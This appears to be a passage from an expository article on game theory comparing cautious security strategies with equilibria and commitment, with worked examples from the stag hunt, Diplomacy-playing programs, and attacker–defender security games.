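The shared part is (A + B)/2, and the opposed part is (A − B)/2 for player 1 and its negative for player 2.

In one example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. If they choose the same place, they split the customers equally.

| Vendor 1, vendor 2 | Payoffs in dollars | Shared part | Opposed part for vendor 1 |
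|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | 120, 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Airport, beach | 240, 200 | 220 | 20 |
| Beach, airport | 600, 80 | 340 | 260 |
| Beach, beach | 300, 100 | 200 | 100 |

Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement they both go there and earn 400 dollars in total. They could earn 680 if vendor 2 went to the airport. If they can sign a binding agreement with payments, they will choose the 680 and argue only about how to divide it, which is a zero-sum game. Kalai and Kalai give each vendor half, or 340 dollars, and then move 100 dollars, the value of the opposed part, from vendor 2 to vendor 1. Vendor 1 therefore earns 600 at the beach and pays 160 of it to vendor 2 for staying away, which leaves vendor 1 with 440 and vendor 2 with 240. A security strategy can be optimal in the bargaining stage of a game like this, even when the vendors gain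 a lot by cooperating.

The split adds one player's payoffs to the other's, so it needs payoffs on a common scale. Kalai and Kalai get a common scale by assuming that the players care only about expected money and can pay each other. Without such an assumption, the split can show a strong common interest where none exists. In the version of matching pennies where Alice's win counts as 100, the shared part is 50 when the pennies match and 0.5 when they differ, even though Bob loses whenever they match.

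### How much caution can cost in a nearly zero-sum game

Suppose the two payoffs in every cell add up to something between −e and e. Let x be any strategy of player 1, whose security level is v₁, and let y be player 2's best response to x. Since y is a best response,

u₂(x, y) ≥ u₂(x, y′) ≥ −u₁(x, y′) − e for every y′.

Choose y′ to be the reply that hurts player 1 most. Player 1 then gets at most v₁, because no strategy guarantees more than that. So u₂(x, y) ≥ −v₁ − e, and

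u₁(x, y) ≤ e − u₂(x, y) ≤ v₁ + 2e.

This applies to every equilibrium, because player 2 plays a best response there, and to every commitment by player 1 that player 2 observes and answers with a best response. A security strategy always earns player 1 at least v₁, so by playing one, player 1 gives up at most 2e compared with its payoff in either case. If player 2 makes mistakes that lower its own payoff by up to δ, the same steps give a limit of 2e + δ.

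To see this in the two-site game, suppose that striking A lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.2, perhaps because it requires better equipment. The defender's payoffs stay the same.

| Defender's payoff, attacker's payoff | Attacker strikes A | Attacker strikes B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards A | 0, −0.2 | −1, 1 |
| Defender guards B | −3, 2.8 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs add up to −0.2 or 0, so e = 0.2 and caution can forgo at most 0.4. The security strategy still guards A with probability 0.75 and guarantees −0.75. The attacker now prefers to strike B when the defender guards A with a probability above 0.7. A defender that announces a probability just over 0.7 therefore loses about 0.70 a night, so caution forgoes only 0.05. In equilibrium, the defender guards A with probability 0.7 and the attacker strikes A a quarter of the time. This also gives the defender −0.75, so caution forgoes nothing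 compared with equilibrium.

If the attacker instead loses the extra 0.2 by striking B, e is the same, but the defender gives up 0.15 by being cautious. The defender can announce a probability just under 0.8, which makes the attacker prefer A, and lose only about 0.60 a night.

Two adjustments can tighten the limit. Multiplying player 2's payoffs by a positive number λ doesn't change its best responses. Nor does adding an amount that depends only on player 1's action, because player 2 can't influence that amount. So the only thing that counts is how much the combined payoff varies within a row:

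limit = the largest difference between two entries of u₁ + λu₂ in the same row.

Any positive λ gives a valid limit, so player 1 can use whichever λ gives the smallest one. The limit therefore does not require payoffs on a common scale, unlike the split into shared and opposed parts. In the game with the extra penalty for striking A, the limit falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

It can't be tightened much further in general, as this game with e = 1 shows:

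| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Go in | −0.1, −0.9 | 1.8, −0.8 |

The row player's security strategy is to stay out, which guarantees 0. But if the row player goes in, the column player prefers Right, which gives the row player 1.8, close to the limit of 2. A cautious row player therefore assumes that the column player will give up 0.1 of its own payoff to hurt it.

However, a player may lose nothing by being cautious even when the limit is large. The limit for the first hot-dog vendor is 280 dollars, but going to the beach is the vendor's security strategy, equilibrium strategy and best commitment, so the vendor loses nothing by being cautious.

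The limit also shows when it is safe to treat money as payoff. Suppose two players play for transfers of up to 100 pounds, and each player's payoff is the logarithm of their wealth. If each starts with 10,000 pounds, the sum of their payoffs varies by 0.5% of the gap in payoff between winning and losing 100 pounds, so caution can lower a player's payoff by at most that much. If each starts with 200 pounds, the limit is 26%.

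*Two Algorithms for Computing Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Pi, Heyman and Gupta, 2021) proves that if the payoffs in two games differ by at most ε in every cell, the players in an equilibrium of one game use only actions that come within 2ε of a best response in the other. Each player's payoffs in the actual game differ from those in the opposed part by at most e/2, so ε can be set to e/2. So if both players use an equilibrium of the opposed part, neither can gain more than e in the actual game by switching.

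### Games that only share their equilibria with a zero-sum game

Software that looks for a zero-sum structure may apply a weaker test than the falling line. Take a game and add to player 1's payoffs an amount that depends only on player 2's action:

ũ₁(a, b) = u₁(a, b) + g(b).

For any given action by player 2, the added amount is the same for all of player 1's actions, so player 1's best responses and the equilibria stay the same. Many papers call such games strategically equivalent, and Pi and colleagues give a fast algorithm for testing whether a game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one. But Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out that the change can alter security strategies.

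The textbook game from earlier, in which row T guaranteed 3 and column M held the row player to 3, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the row player now also gets 10 whenever the column player chooses M or R, and the column player's payoffs stay as they were. The row player's payoffs become:

| | L | M | R | Row's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 4 | 13 | 15 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 12 | 11 | 6 |

The only equilibrium is still T against M, and it now gives the row player 13. But the worst case is now in column L, where B is better than T, so the security strategy switches from T to B. The column player's best response to B is R, which gives the row player 11. Caution therefore leaves the row player 2 below the equilibrium payoff, whereas it lost nothing in the original game.

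The attacker's extra cost of 0.2 for striking A causes the same problem. Adding 0.2 to the defender's payoffs whenever the attacker strikes A makes the game zero-sum without changing its equilibria. A program that solves this zero-sum version will recommend guarding A with probability 0.7 and report a guarantee of −0.7. In the actual game, that mix guarantees only −0.9, while the security strategy guarantees −0.75.

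Dahan and Amin (2016), in *Security Games in Network Flow Problems*, study a more realistic case in which a defender pays to send goods through a network and an attacker pays to cut links. Cutting a link costs the attacker an amount equal to the link's capacity. The attacker's costs make the game non-zero-sum, but Dahan and Amin prove that it is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game and use this to compute equilibria. Suppose the network can carry 3 units, each unit costs the defender 3 to send and is worth 6 to the defender if it arrives, and each lost unit is worth 2 to the attacker. In one equilibrium, the defender sends all 3 units half the time and nothing otherwise. The defender's expected payoff is 0 in every equilibrium.

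The defender's security strategy is to send nothing, because the attacker could cut every route. But if the defender commits to sending the full load slightly less than half the time, every attack leaves the attacker worse off than not attacking. An attacker that maximizes its own payoff then leaves the network alone, and the defender earns nearly ½ × 3 × (6 − 3) = 4.5, compared with 0 from the security strategy.

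Strategic equivalence to a zero-sum game is also weak evidence that the players want opposite things. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2016) identifies games that are equivalent both to a zero-sum game and to one where the players have identical payoffs. For example, suppose each of two players can pick up a coin worth 1 that the other can't reach. If each player also loses 1 whenever the other picks up a coin, the game becomes zero-sum. If each gains 1 instead, their payoffs become identical. In all three versions, the only equilibrium is for both players to pick up their coins.

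Many security games, which model guards and attackers, fail even this weaker test. According to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, such games are not in general strategically equivalent to any zero-sum game.

Some added amounts are harmless, and whether they are depends on whose caution is in question. Player 1's caution is optimal against a maximizer whenever

u₂(a, b) = −λu₁(a, b) + h(a), with λ > 0,

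where h(a) depends only on player 1's own action. Player 2 can't change h(a), so its best response to any strategy of player 1 is still the reply that hurts player 1 most. On the plot, the outcomes for each of player 1's actions must lie on a falling line, and these lines must be parallel but need not coincide.

A player's own costs therefore don't make its caution suboptimal, as long as it counts them in its payoffs. Suppose the game is zero-sum apart from a cost of 0.4 to the defender each time it guards A. The defender's security strategy still guards A with probability 0.75 and now guarantees −1.05, and no equilibrium or commitment gives the defender more. The opponent's costs are the ones to look for, because they can make caution suboptimal. If the attacker instead bears an extra cost of 0.2 when it strikes A, the attacker's security strategy guarantees it 0.7, the most it can get from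 any equilibrium or commitment, but the defender can lose 0.05 by playing its own security strategy.

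## What caution costs or saves when interests are not fully opposed

The losses an attacker would suffer can deter the attack that a defender has prepared for, making the defender's caution wasteful. The same thing happens on a larger scale in mixed-motive games, where the two sides share some interests. If the most damaging reply also hurts the opponent, a payoff-maximizing opponent will avoid it, and the cautious player may have given up payoff to guard against it unnecessarily. The player's loss can be large or zero, and in some games two cautious players both do better than they would in equilibrium.

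### Preparing for moves that nobody would make

In the stag hunt, two hunters choose separately what to hunt. Catching a stag takes both of them and is worth 4 to each. Either can catch a hare alone, which is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 0 |
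| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 | 3 |

Hunting hare is the security strategy, and mixing doesn't improve on it, because any chance of hunting stag lowers the payoff against a partner who hunts hare. Two cautious hunters get 3 each when they could have had 4. The stag hunter's worst case is a partner who hunts hare, but that partner would give up 1 of its own payoff by abandoning the stag. In a zero-sum game, an opponent never has to pay to hurt the player. (The limit on the cost of caution in nearly zero-sum games is useless here, since it comes to just over 4, the whole range of the payoffs.)

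The cautious hunter's fear is reasonable, though. The partner may hunt hare out of the same caution, with no wish to hurt anyone, and both hunting hare is an equilibrium. If the partner hunts stag with probability c, hunting stag is worth 4c on average and hunting hare is worth 3, so stag is the better choice only when c is above 3/4. Hargreaves Heap and Seven list a version in which cautious hunters lose more. A hare is worth 3 to a hunter whose partner goes after the stag but only 2 if both hunt hare, so two cautious hunters get 2 each instead of the 4 each they would get by both hunting stag.

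In the stag hunt, two cautious players at least end up in an equilibrium. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) describes a game where they don't. A father and daughter want to cross a street as an autonomous vehicle approaches. The vehicle can maintain its speed, decelerate or stop, and the family can wait or cross. If the vehicle maintains its speed and the family crosses, the payoffs are −50 for the vehicle and −100 for the family. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria. Either the vehicle maintains its speed and the family waits, or the vehicle stops and the family crosses.

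The vehicle's security strategy is to stop, which gives it a payoff of 0 whatever the family does. The family's security strategy is to wait on the pavement. If both are cautious, neither gets anywhere, because each is guarding against a collision that the other also wants to avoid. Either could do better by moving, since it is safe to move while the other stays still.

### When caution is not to blame

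The prisoner's dilemma also ends badly for two cautious players, but a maximizer would do no better in their place. Each player either cooperates or defects:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting is both the security strategy and the best response to anything the other player does. Cautious players and maximizers therefore both defect, and each gets 1 whichever type they face. Each would get 3 if both cooperated, but neither player can reach that outcome by cooperating alone. An enforceable agreement or a longer game would help.

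Suppose they play 100 rounds. Defecting every time guarantees a total of 100, and no strategy guarantees more, because the opponent can defect every time too. A player that cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for the rest of the game, is guaranteed 99. Its worst case is an opponent that defects from the start, which leaves it with 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99.

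A maximizer that knows it faces this strategy cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last, because defecting earlier would lose it more than it gains. The player gets 3 × 99 = 297, so lowering its guarantee by 1% has nearly tripled its payoff. This requires the opponent to know or learn the strategy, because two players who reason backwards from a known last round will defect throughout. A player can take this small risk if it only requires a good-enough worst case, but not if it follows a strict security strategy.

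### The same payoff with less risk

The economist John Harsanyi drew attention in the 1960s to games he called unprofitable, in which players who use their equilibrium strategies expect no more than they could have guaranteed themselves. Hargreaves Heap and Seven discuss this example of his:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, the row player chooses Top with probability 4/5 and the column player chooses Left with probability 1/2. The expected payoffs are 3/2 for the row player and 8/5 for the column player. The row player's security strategy is to choose Top with probability 1/4, which earns 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2 against Left and 3/4 × 2 = 3/2 against Right. The column player's security strategy is to choose Left with probability 2/5, which earns 8/5 against either row. Each player can therefore guarantee its equilibrium payoff.

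The equilibrium strategies do not have this guarantee. If the column player chooses Right instead of tossing a coin, the row player earns only 0.4 from its equilibrium mix. The column player risks much less, because it earns at least 1.5 from its own equilibrium mix.

The tie arises because each player mixes to keep the other indifferent. The column player's equilibrium coin toss makes Top and Bottom equally good for the row player, and in this game it also holds the row player's best payoff as low as possible. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that, in general, a player's equilibrium payoff equals its security level exactly when the opponent's equilibrium strategy is a minimax strategy. The same tie arose for the defender who counted each loss as its square. Pruzhansky (2011), in *Some interesting properties of maximin strategies*, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such ties in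 games with any number of players.

Harsanyi thought that rational players should use their security strategies in these games. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler tended to agree in 1972, and Aumann wrote in 1985 that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". If two strategies have the same expected payoff and only one guarantees it, the guarantee seems to be a decisive reason to choose that one.

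However, the two security strategies are not an equilibrium. A column player that expects the row player to be cautious can choose Left every time and earn 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 4 = 3.25, twice its guarantee. This doesn't hurt the row player, whose security mix still earns 3/2. But a row player that anticipates this would rather choose Top and earn 3, after which the column player would rather choose Right, and so on. Caution is therefore good advice for one player, but a poor prediction of what two players will do. John Morgan and Martin Sefton tested such games in the laboratory in 2002, and Hargreaves Heap and Seven report that the subjects sometimes favoured the security strategy and sometimes the equilibrium one.

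### When two cautious players do better

Hargreaves Heap and Seven go further and show that two cautious players can both earn more than they would in any equilibrium. Their main example is symmetric, so it is enough to give the row player's payoffs:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| y | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| z | 8 | 4 | 3 |

The only equilibrium has both players choosing x half the time and y and z a quarter of the time each. The security strategy never uses x, because x earns nothing against z. It chooses y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8. The expected payoffs are:

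| Player's strategy | Against an equilibrium player | Against a cautious player | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mix | 5.75 | 5.625 | 2.5 |
| Security mix | 5.75 | 6.125 | 5.5 |
| Best response to the opponent | 5.75 | 7.625 | |

Two cautious players get 6.125 each, while two players in equilibrium get 5.75 each. A cautious player also gets 5.75 against an equilibrium player, who gets 5.625. Hargreaves Heap and Seven use these payoffs to answer an old evolutionary argument in economics, that competition eliminates anyone who doesn't maximize. In a population where everyone follows one of these two mixes, cautious players would do better and spread.

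An equilibrium player does not fully maximize, however, because it keeps the same mixed strategy even against a predictable opponent. A maximizer that knew its opponent was cautious would choose y and get 7.625. The cautious player would then get 6.5, which is less than the maximizer gets but more than either player gets in equilibrium.

In another of their examples, the cautious player comes out ahead of the maximizer as well. The payoffs are only ranks from 1 to 9, and the players don't randomize. Two cautious players get 6 each, and two equilibrium players get 5 each. A player who best responds to the cautious strategy gets 7, while the cautious player gets 8.

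#### Why caution can help both sides

A model of conflict in the same paper shows the mechanism more clearly. Two players each have resources R and divide them between arms and production. If they spend g₁ and g₂ on arms, player 1 gets a share of everything produced:

u₁ = [g₁ / (g₁ + g₂)] × (2R − g₁ − g₂).

In equilibrium, each player spends half its resources on arms and ends up with 0.5R. A cautious player assumes that the opponent will spend everything on arms. Extra arms would then increase the player's share only slowly, so it spends just (√2 − 1)R, or about 0.41R, on them. When both players are cautious, they still split the output equally, but they spend less on arms and produce more, so each gets about 0.59R, although neither intended to help the other.

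This gain depends on both sides being cautious, but a cautious player risks very little. A maximizer that knows its opponent spends 0.41R on arms will spend about 0.50R and earn 0.59R. The cautious player then gets 0.496R, less than 1% below the equilibrium payoff.

Caution can help or hurt in the same model, depending on the cost of protection. Hargreaves Heap and Seven consider two owners of a shared system who each pay for a protective measure, and one successful measure is enough. Suppose protection is worth 1 to each owner, and a measure that succeeds with probability x costs x². In equilibrium, each owner relies partly on the other and chooses x = 1/3. A cautious owner assumes the other will do nothing and chooses x = 1/2. Two cautious owners protect the system 75% of the time instead of 56%, and each gets 0.50 instead of 0.44. But if protection costs half as much, each cautious owner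 chooses x = 1, although one such measure would be enough. Each then gets 0.5, compared with 0.625 in the equilibrium where both invest equally.

#### How common this is

When two players have only two actions each, mutual caution can't leave both better off than they would be in every equilibrium. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove this and illustrate it with the game of chicken. Two cautious players get 2 each, which is more than the 4/3 each gets in the mixed equilibrium. But the game also has two pure equilibria, which give 4 to one player and 1 to the other, so in each of these one player does better than under mutual caution.

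A third action for either player changes this. They prove that games where mutual caution strictly beats every equilibrium for both players fill a region of positive volume in the space of all payoff tables exactly when both players have at least two actions and one has at least three. Such games therefore don't depend on a numerical coincidence, and small changes to the payoffs almost never destroy the advantage. But the theorem does not establish how large the region is, and games where equilibrium beats caution for both players also fill a region of positive volume.

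For a rough idea of frequency, Hargreaves Heap and Seven counted all 60,480 symmetric games with three actions, payoffs ranked from 1 to 9 and no randomizing. A third of them have exactly one equilibrium:

| Games with exactly one equilibrium | Share |
|---|---|
| Mutual caution and equilibrium coincide | 72.72% |
| Equilibrium is better for both players | 23.42% |
| Mutual caution is better for both players | 3.86% |

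They correctly conclude that neither rule dominates overall, but when the two rules lead to different outcomes in these games, the equilibrium rule does better about six times as often as the cautious one. The case for caution rests more on its guaranteed payoff, which is higher than the equilibrium strategy's in 27.28% of these games and never lower.

Caution looks better when a game has several equilibria and the players can't agree on one. In a five-action example from the same paper, the two equilibria give payoffs of (4, 2) and (3, 5), but players who aim for different equilibria get nothing. If each picks one of the two at random, both have an expected payoff of (4 + 0 + 0 + 3)/4 = (2 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, less than the 2 each could have guaranteed by playing cautiously.

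Whether caution raises or lowers players' payoffs depends on how much each player's choices help or harm the other, which can't be inferred from their incentives alone. In the symmetric game with actions x, y and z, changing each player's payoff by −4 when the opponent chooses x and by +3 when it chooses y or z leaves best responses unchanged. But the security strategy is now to choose z, and two cautious players get 6 each, compared with 5.25 in equilibrium. If we then add 1 to each player's payoff when the opponent chooses y and subtract 1 when it chooses z, best responses, security strategies and the equilibrium payoff all stay the same, but two cautious players get only 5 each.

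### Guarding against limited deviations

A player doesn't have to choose between trusting the opponent completely and assuming the worst. Lanzetti and colleagues define a strategically robust equilibrium, in which each player guards against a limited range of deviations from what the other is expected to do. A pair (x̄, ȳ) is one if

x̄ maximizes [min over y in B(ȳ, ε) of u₁(x, y)],

and the same holds for player 2. Here B(ȳ, ε) contains every mixed strategy that is within a distance ε of ȳ. In the simplest version, the distance is the share of probability that has to move from one action to another, so ε = 0.1 means that the opponent may shift up to 10% of its probability to other actions. With ε = 0 the definition gives an ordinary equilibrium, and with a large enough ε it gives security strategies.

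In a two-player zero-sum game, the choice of ε makes no difference, because a pair of security strategies satisfies the definition for every ε. In other games it can matter a lot. In the stag hunt with a safe 3, a player that expects its partner to hunt stag can count on at least 4(1 − ε) from hunting stag too. That is at least as good as the safe 3 when ε is at most 1/4, so a moderately cautious pair can still earn 4 each. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players defect at every ε.

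For the street-crossing game, Lanzetti and colleagues find these outcomes:

| Robustness level ε | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | Vehicle maintains speed and family waits; vehicle stops and family crosses; a mixed equilibrium |
| 0.03 to 0.11 | Vehicle decelerates and family waits; vehicle stops and family crosses; a mixed equilibrium |
| 0.11 to 0.65 | Vehicle decelerates and family waits |
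| 0.66 and above | Vehicle stops and family waits |

Most human drivers would slow down for a waiting family, according to Lanzetti and colleagues, but neither ordinary equilibrium nor full caution allows it. If the family were certain to wait, the vehicle would maintain its speed. Once 3% of pedestrians cross when they should wait, decelerating has a higher average payoff than maintaining speed, and the payoff varies less. Gridlock returns only when each side prepares for the other to deviate about two-thirds of the time.

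They also report that both players' payoffs often rise as ε grows, an effect they call "coordination via robustification". One of their examples is an inspection game between a worker and an employer, with the worker's payoff first:

| | Employer inspects | Employer doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Worker shirks | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
| Worker works | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

In equilibrium, the worker shirks half the time and the employer inspects half the time. A worker who allows for more frequent inspections than expected finds shirking worthwhile only if the expected rate is below one half. An employer who allows for extra shirking stops inspecting only if it expects less than 50% shirking. For ε below 0.5, both probabilities therefore fall to 0.5 − ε, which gives these payoffs:

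| Robustness level ε | Chance of shirking | Chance of inspection | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equilibrium) | 50% | 50% | 5 | −2.5 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 5.625 | 0.625 |
| 0.4 | 10% | 10% | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| 1 (security strategies) | 0% | 100% | 5 | 0 |

The employer does much better with partial caution than with either extreme, but only if the worker is cautious too. If the employer inspects 25% of the time and the worker is a maximizer, the worker always shirks and earns 7.5, while the employer's expected payoff is −8.75, compared with the −5 its security strategy would have guaranteed. A robustness level protects a player only within the range it covers, and a maximizing opponent may go far outside that range.

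Lanzetti and colleagues find similar gains when two people decide whether to contribute to a public good, when two drivers choose routes through a network, and when four firms choose how much to sell in three markets. They use a simpler market with two firms to show why. Each firm guards against overproduction by its rival and so acts as if its own production cost were higher. Both firms produce less, and the price rises. The firms gain, but their customers pay more. Caution can therefore act as an unspoken agreement between the players that harms people outside the game.

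The method is at least practical. A strategically robust equilibrium exists under the standard conditions that guarantee an ordinary equilibrium, and finding either one is in the same complexity class. In two-player games, the same kind of solver works for both.

### Adding a third player

With a third player, cautious play can stop being optimal even if the payoffs always add up to zero. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, by Cai, Candogan and colleagues, studies games on a network, where each player plays a two-player game with each neighbour and uses the same action in all of them. One small example has three players, here called Ann, Bob and Carol. Bob and Carol can each show heads or tails, but Ann can only show heads.

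- Ann wins 1 from Bob if their coins match and loses 1 to him if they differ.
- Bob wins 1 from Carol if their coins match and loses 1 to her if they differ.

Every win is someone else's loss, so the total is always zero. Carol's security strategy is to toss her coin, which guarantees her 0. But if she does, Bob can't affect his expected result against her, so he cares only about beating Ann and shows tails. Carol could then earn 1 by showing heads. Hence Carol doesn't use her security strategy in any equilibrium.

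Carol's caution is wasteful because she assumes Bob's only aim is to beat her. Her worst case is that Bob matches her coin, but Bob is also trying to win a game against Ann.

Equilibrium payoffs are no longer unique either. Carol shows heads in every equilibrium, but Bob can show tails every time, which gives Carol 1 and Ann −1, or toss his coin, which gives everyone 0. Carol's payoff therefore depends on how Bob chooses between options that are equally good for him.

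A player may also lose when the players follow different equilibria. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol can all show either side of their coins, and Carol now wins 1 from Ann if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. All three showing heads is an equilibrium, and so is all three showing tails. If Ann follows the tails equilibrium while the others follow the heads one, Carol loses 2, but she would have won 2 by showing tails.

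Cai and colleagues prove that linear programming can still find an equilibrium of any zero-sum game on such a network. They also note that if all players use low-regret learning rules, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. Self-play training can therefore still work in these games, but the strategy it finds need not be a security strategy and may do badly against players trained separately.

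#### When the others coordinate

A player's security level assumes that all the others act together. Their ability to hold the player to that level depends on whether they can coordinate. Suppose a defender guards one of two sites and two attackers each choose one to strike. The defender loses 1 if both attackers strike the unguarded site and nothing otherwise.

The defender's security strategy is to toss a coin, which guarantees that it loses at most 1/2 on average. If the two attackers share a secret coin toss, they can use it to both strike A or both strike B, and the defender loses exactly 1/2 on average whatever it does. If each attacker has to randomize alone, they will often strike different targets. The best they can do is toss separate coins, and the defender then loses only 1/4 on average.

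If the attackers share a goal and a coin, they count as one player by Williams's rule, and von Neumann's theorem applies again. Without the coin, the defender can guarantee no more than −1/2, but the attackers can hold it to no less than −1/4, even though they still share a goal. For a defender facing several AI agents, it therefore matters both whether they share a goal and whether they can coordinate their randomness without the defender finding out.

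### Self-play in Diplomacy

When a game has more than two players, cooperation can help some of them even if the game is constant-sum. In the board game Diplomacy, seven European powers compete for territory, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. The game is constant-sum if its scoring rule divides a fixed total, but a power can rarely advance far without help from another. A player that assumed the other six would unite against it would expect to lose whatever it did, so planning for the worst case would hardly help it choose a move.

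Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play, with no data from human games. DORA reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game without communication, the same approach produced an agent whose play was incompatible with that of agents initially trained on human games. Bakhtin and colleagues took this as the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria, and suggested that self-play alone may not be enough to reach superhuman strength in it.

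The theory predicts this pattern. Equilibrium strategies work against unfamiliar opponents in a two-player zero-sum game. With seven players, however, self-play may settle on one of many possible sets of conventions, and those conventions fail when the other players have learned different ones.

The researchers' next program, Diplodocus, learned by self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants in 2022, two versions of it had higher average scores than anyone else who played more than two games. Later that year, Meta's program Cicero played the full game, including negotiation in ordinary language. It scored more than double the human average over 40 online games and finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than once. Both programs relied on a model of how people actually play rather than assuming the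 worst about the other players.

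## Applying the test to attack and defence of computer systems

An attack on a computer system looks much more like a zero-sum game than Diplomacy does. There are usually two sides, and the control that an intruder gains is control that the owner loses. But their payoffs differ in several ways:

- An attack costs the attacker time, computing power and the risk of exposure, and the defender doesn't gain what the attacker spends.
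- The two sides may value the same target differently. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* cites the example of a target's propaganda value, which can matter a lot to an attacker and little to the defender. Even if they rank the targets in the same order, they may weigh large losses differently, like the defender who squared each loss.
- The attacker may be indifferent to the harm it does. A thief who wants one file gains nothing from the outage that the theft causes.
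- A fix can protect many defenders at once. If one company finds a flaw in widely used software and publishes a patch, the attacker loses access to everyone who installs it.

Attack costs, differing values and indifference can all make a worst-case defence wasteful. The shared benefit of a fix does not make it wasteful, because that benefit depends only on whether the defender publishes the fix. But a defender whose payoffs do not include the benefit to other users may not bother to publish the fix.

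### Guards and targets

The standard model of such conflicts is the security game. A defender has fewer guards than targets, and an attacker strikes one target. The only restriction on the payoffs is that a guard at the struck target helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The two-site game is a zero-sum example. In other security games, both sides gain if the attacker switches from a sensitive, well-guarded target to an unguarded one that the defender hardly values.

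*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* gives an example in which the defender's minimax and security strategies differ. The defender has one guard for three targets. If the attacker strikes an unguarded target, the attacker gets 1 and the defender gets 0. If the target is guarded, the attacker gets 0 and the defender gets 1 at target 1, 2 at target 2 or 3 at target 3.

The defender's security strategy makes the defender's payoff the same wherever the attacker strikes. If gᵢ is the probability of guarding target i, then g₁ = 2g₂ = 3g₃, which gives probabilities of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. The minimax strategy instead makes the attacker's payoff, 1 − gᵢ, the same everywhere, so the defender guards each target with probability 1/3.

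| Defender's strategy | Defender's payoff if target 1, 2 or 3 is struck | Most the attacker can get |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 2/3 |
| Security: 6/11, 3/11, 2/11 | 6/11, 6/11, 6/11 | 9/11 |

The security strategy keeps the guard mostly at target 1, where catching the attacker is worth least, because a strike there would otherwise be the defender's worst case. The attacker responds by striking target 3.

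In equilibrium, the defender uses the minimax strategy and the attacker strikes the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. The defender's expected payoff is then 6/11, the same amount its security strategy guarantees. But a defender that can announce its strategy does better by guarding target 3 slightly less than the other two. The attacker then strikes target 3, and the defender's payoff is almost 1, about 0.45 more than the security strategy guarantees.

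### Why the defender should cap the attacker's gain

In every security game with a single strike, the defender's equilibrium strategies are the same as its minimax strategies. To see why, let yᵢ be the probability that the attacker strikes target i, and let ΔDᵢ be how much a guard there is worth to the defender if the strike comes. Changing the guard probabilities from g to g′ changes the defender's expected payoff by

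Σ yᵢ (g′ᵢ − gᵢ) ΔDᵢ.

Now construct a zero-sum version of the game by keeping the attacker's payoffs and making the defender's payoffs their negatives. In this version, a guard at a struck target is worth ΔAᵢ to the defender, which is what the guard costs the attacker. Change the attacker's probabilities as well, so that

ȳᵢ is proportional to yᵢ ΔDᵢ / ΔAᵢ.

Changing the guard probabilities then affects the defender's payoff equally in both games, up to a constant positive factor, so the defender's best responses are the same. The attacker's payoffs haven't changed, and the attacker strikes the same targets under ȳ as under y, so ȳ is a best response whenever y is. Each equilibrium of the original game therefore matches an equilibrium of the zero-sum version with the same guard probabilities. In the zero-sum version, the defender's equilibrium strategies are its minimax strategies, which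 depend only on the attacker's payoffs.

Oddly, a defender's equilibrium strategy therefore doesn't depend on how much it minds losing each target. Those values affect only how the attacker randomizes. As in zero-sum games, the defender also doesn't need to guess which equilibrium the attacker has in mind.

A defender that looks only at its own losses can end up guarding the wrong target. The same paper gives this example, with the defender's payoff first:

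| | Attacker strikes 1 | Attacker strikes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards 1 | 0, 2 | −3, 1 |
| Defender guards 2 | −1, 3 | −2, 0 |

Losing target 2 would hurt the defender more, so the security strategy guards it, which guarantees a payoff of at least −2. But the attacker gains more from even a guarded target 1 than from an unguarded target 2, so it always strikes target 1. The cautious defender therefore gets −1, whereas guarding target 1 would have given it 0.

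Capping the attacker's gain is the better kind of caution here, but it requires knowing what the attacker wants. If the attacker actually wants to hurt the defender, the defender loses 3 by guarding target 1.

### When an announcement changes the answer

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* has an example, which isn't itself a security game, where announcing a strategy changes which one is best. The row player's payoff comes first:

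| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Top earns the row player 1 more than Bottom whatever the column player does, so it is both the security strategy and the equilibrium strategy. The column player responds with Left, and the row player gets 1. If the row player instead commits to choosing Bottom slightly more than half the time, the column player prefers Right, and the row player gets almost 2.5. The commitment lowers the row player's guaranteed payoff from 1 to about 0.5, because the column player could still choose Left, but would earn less that way.

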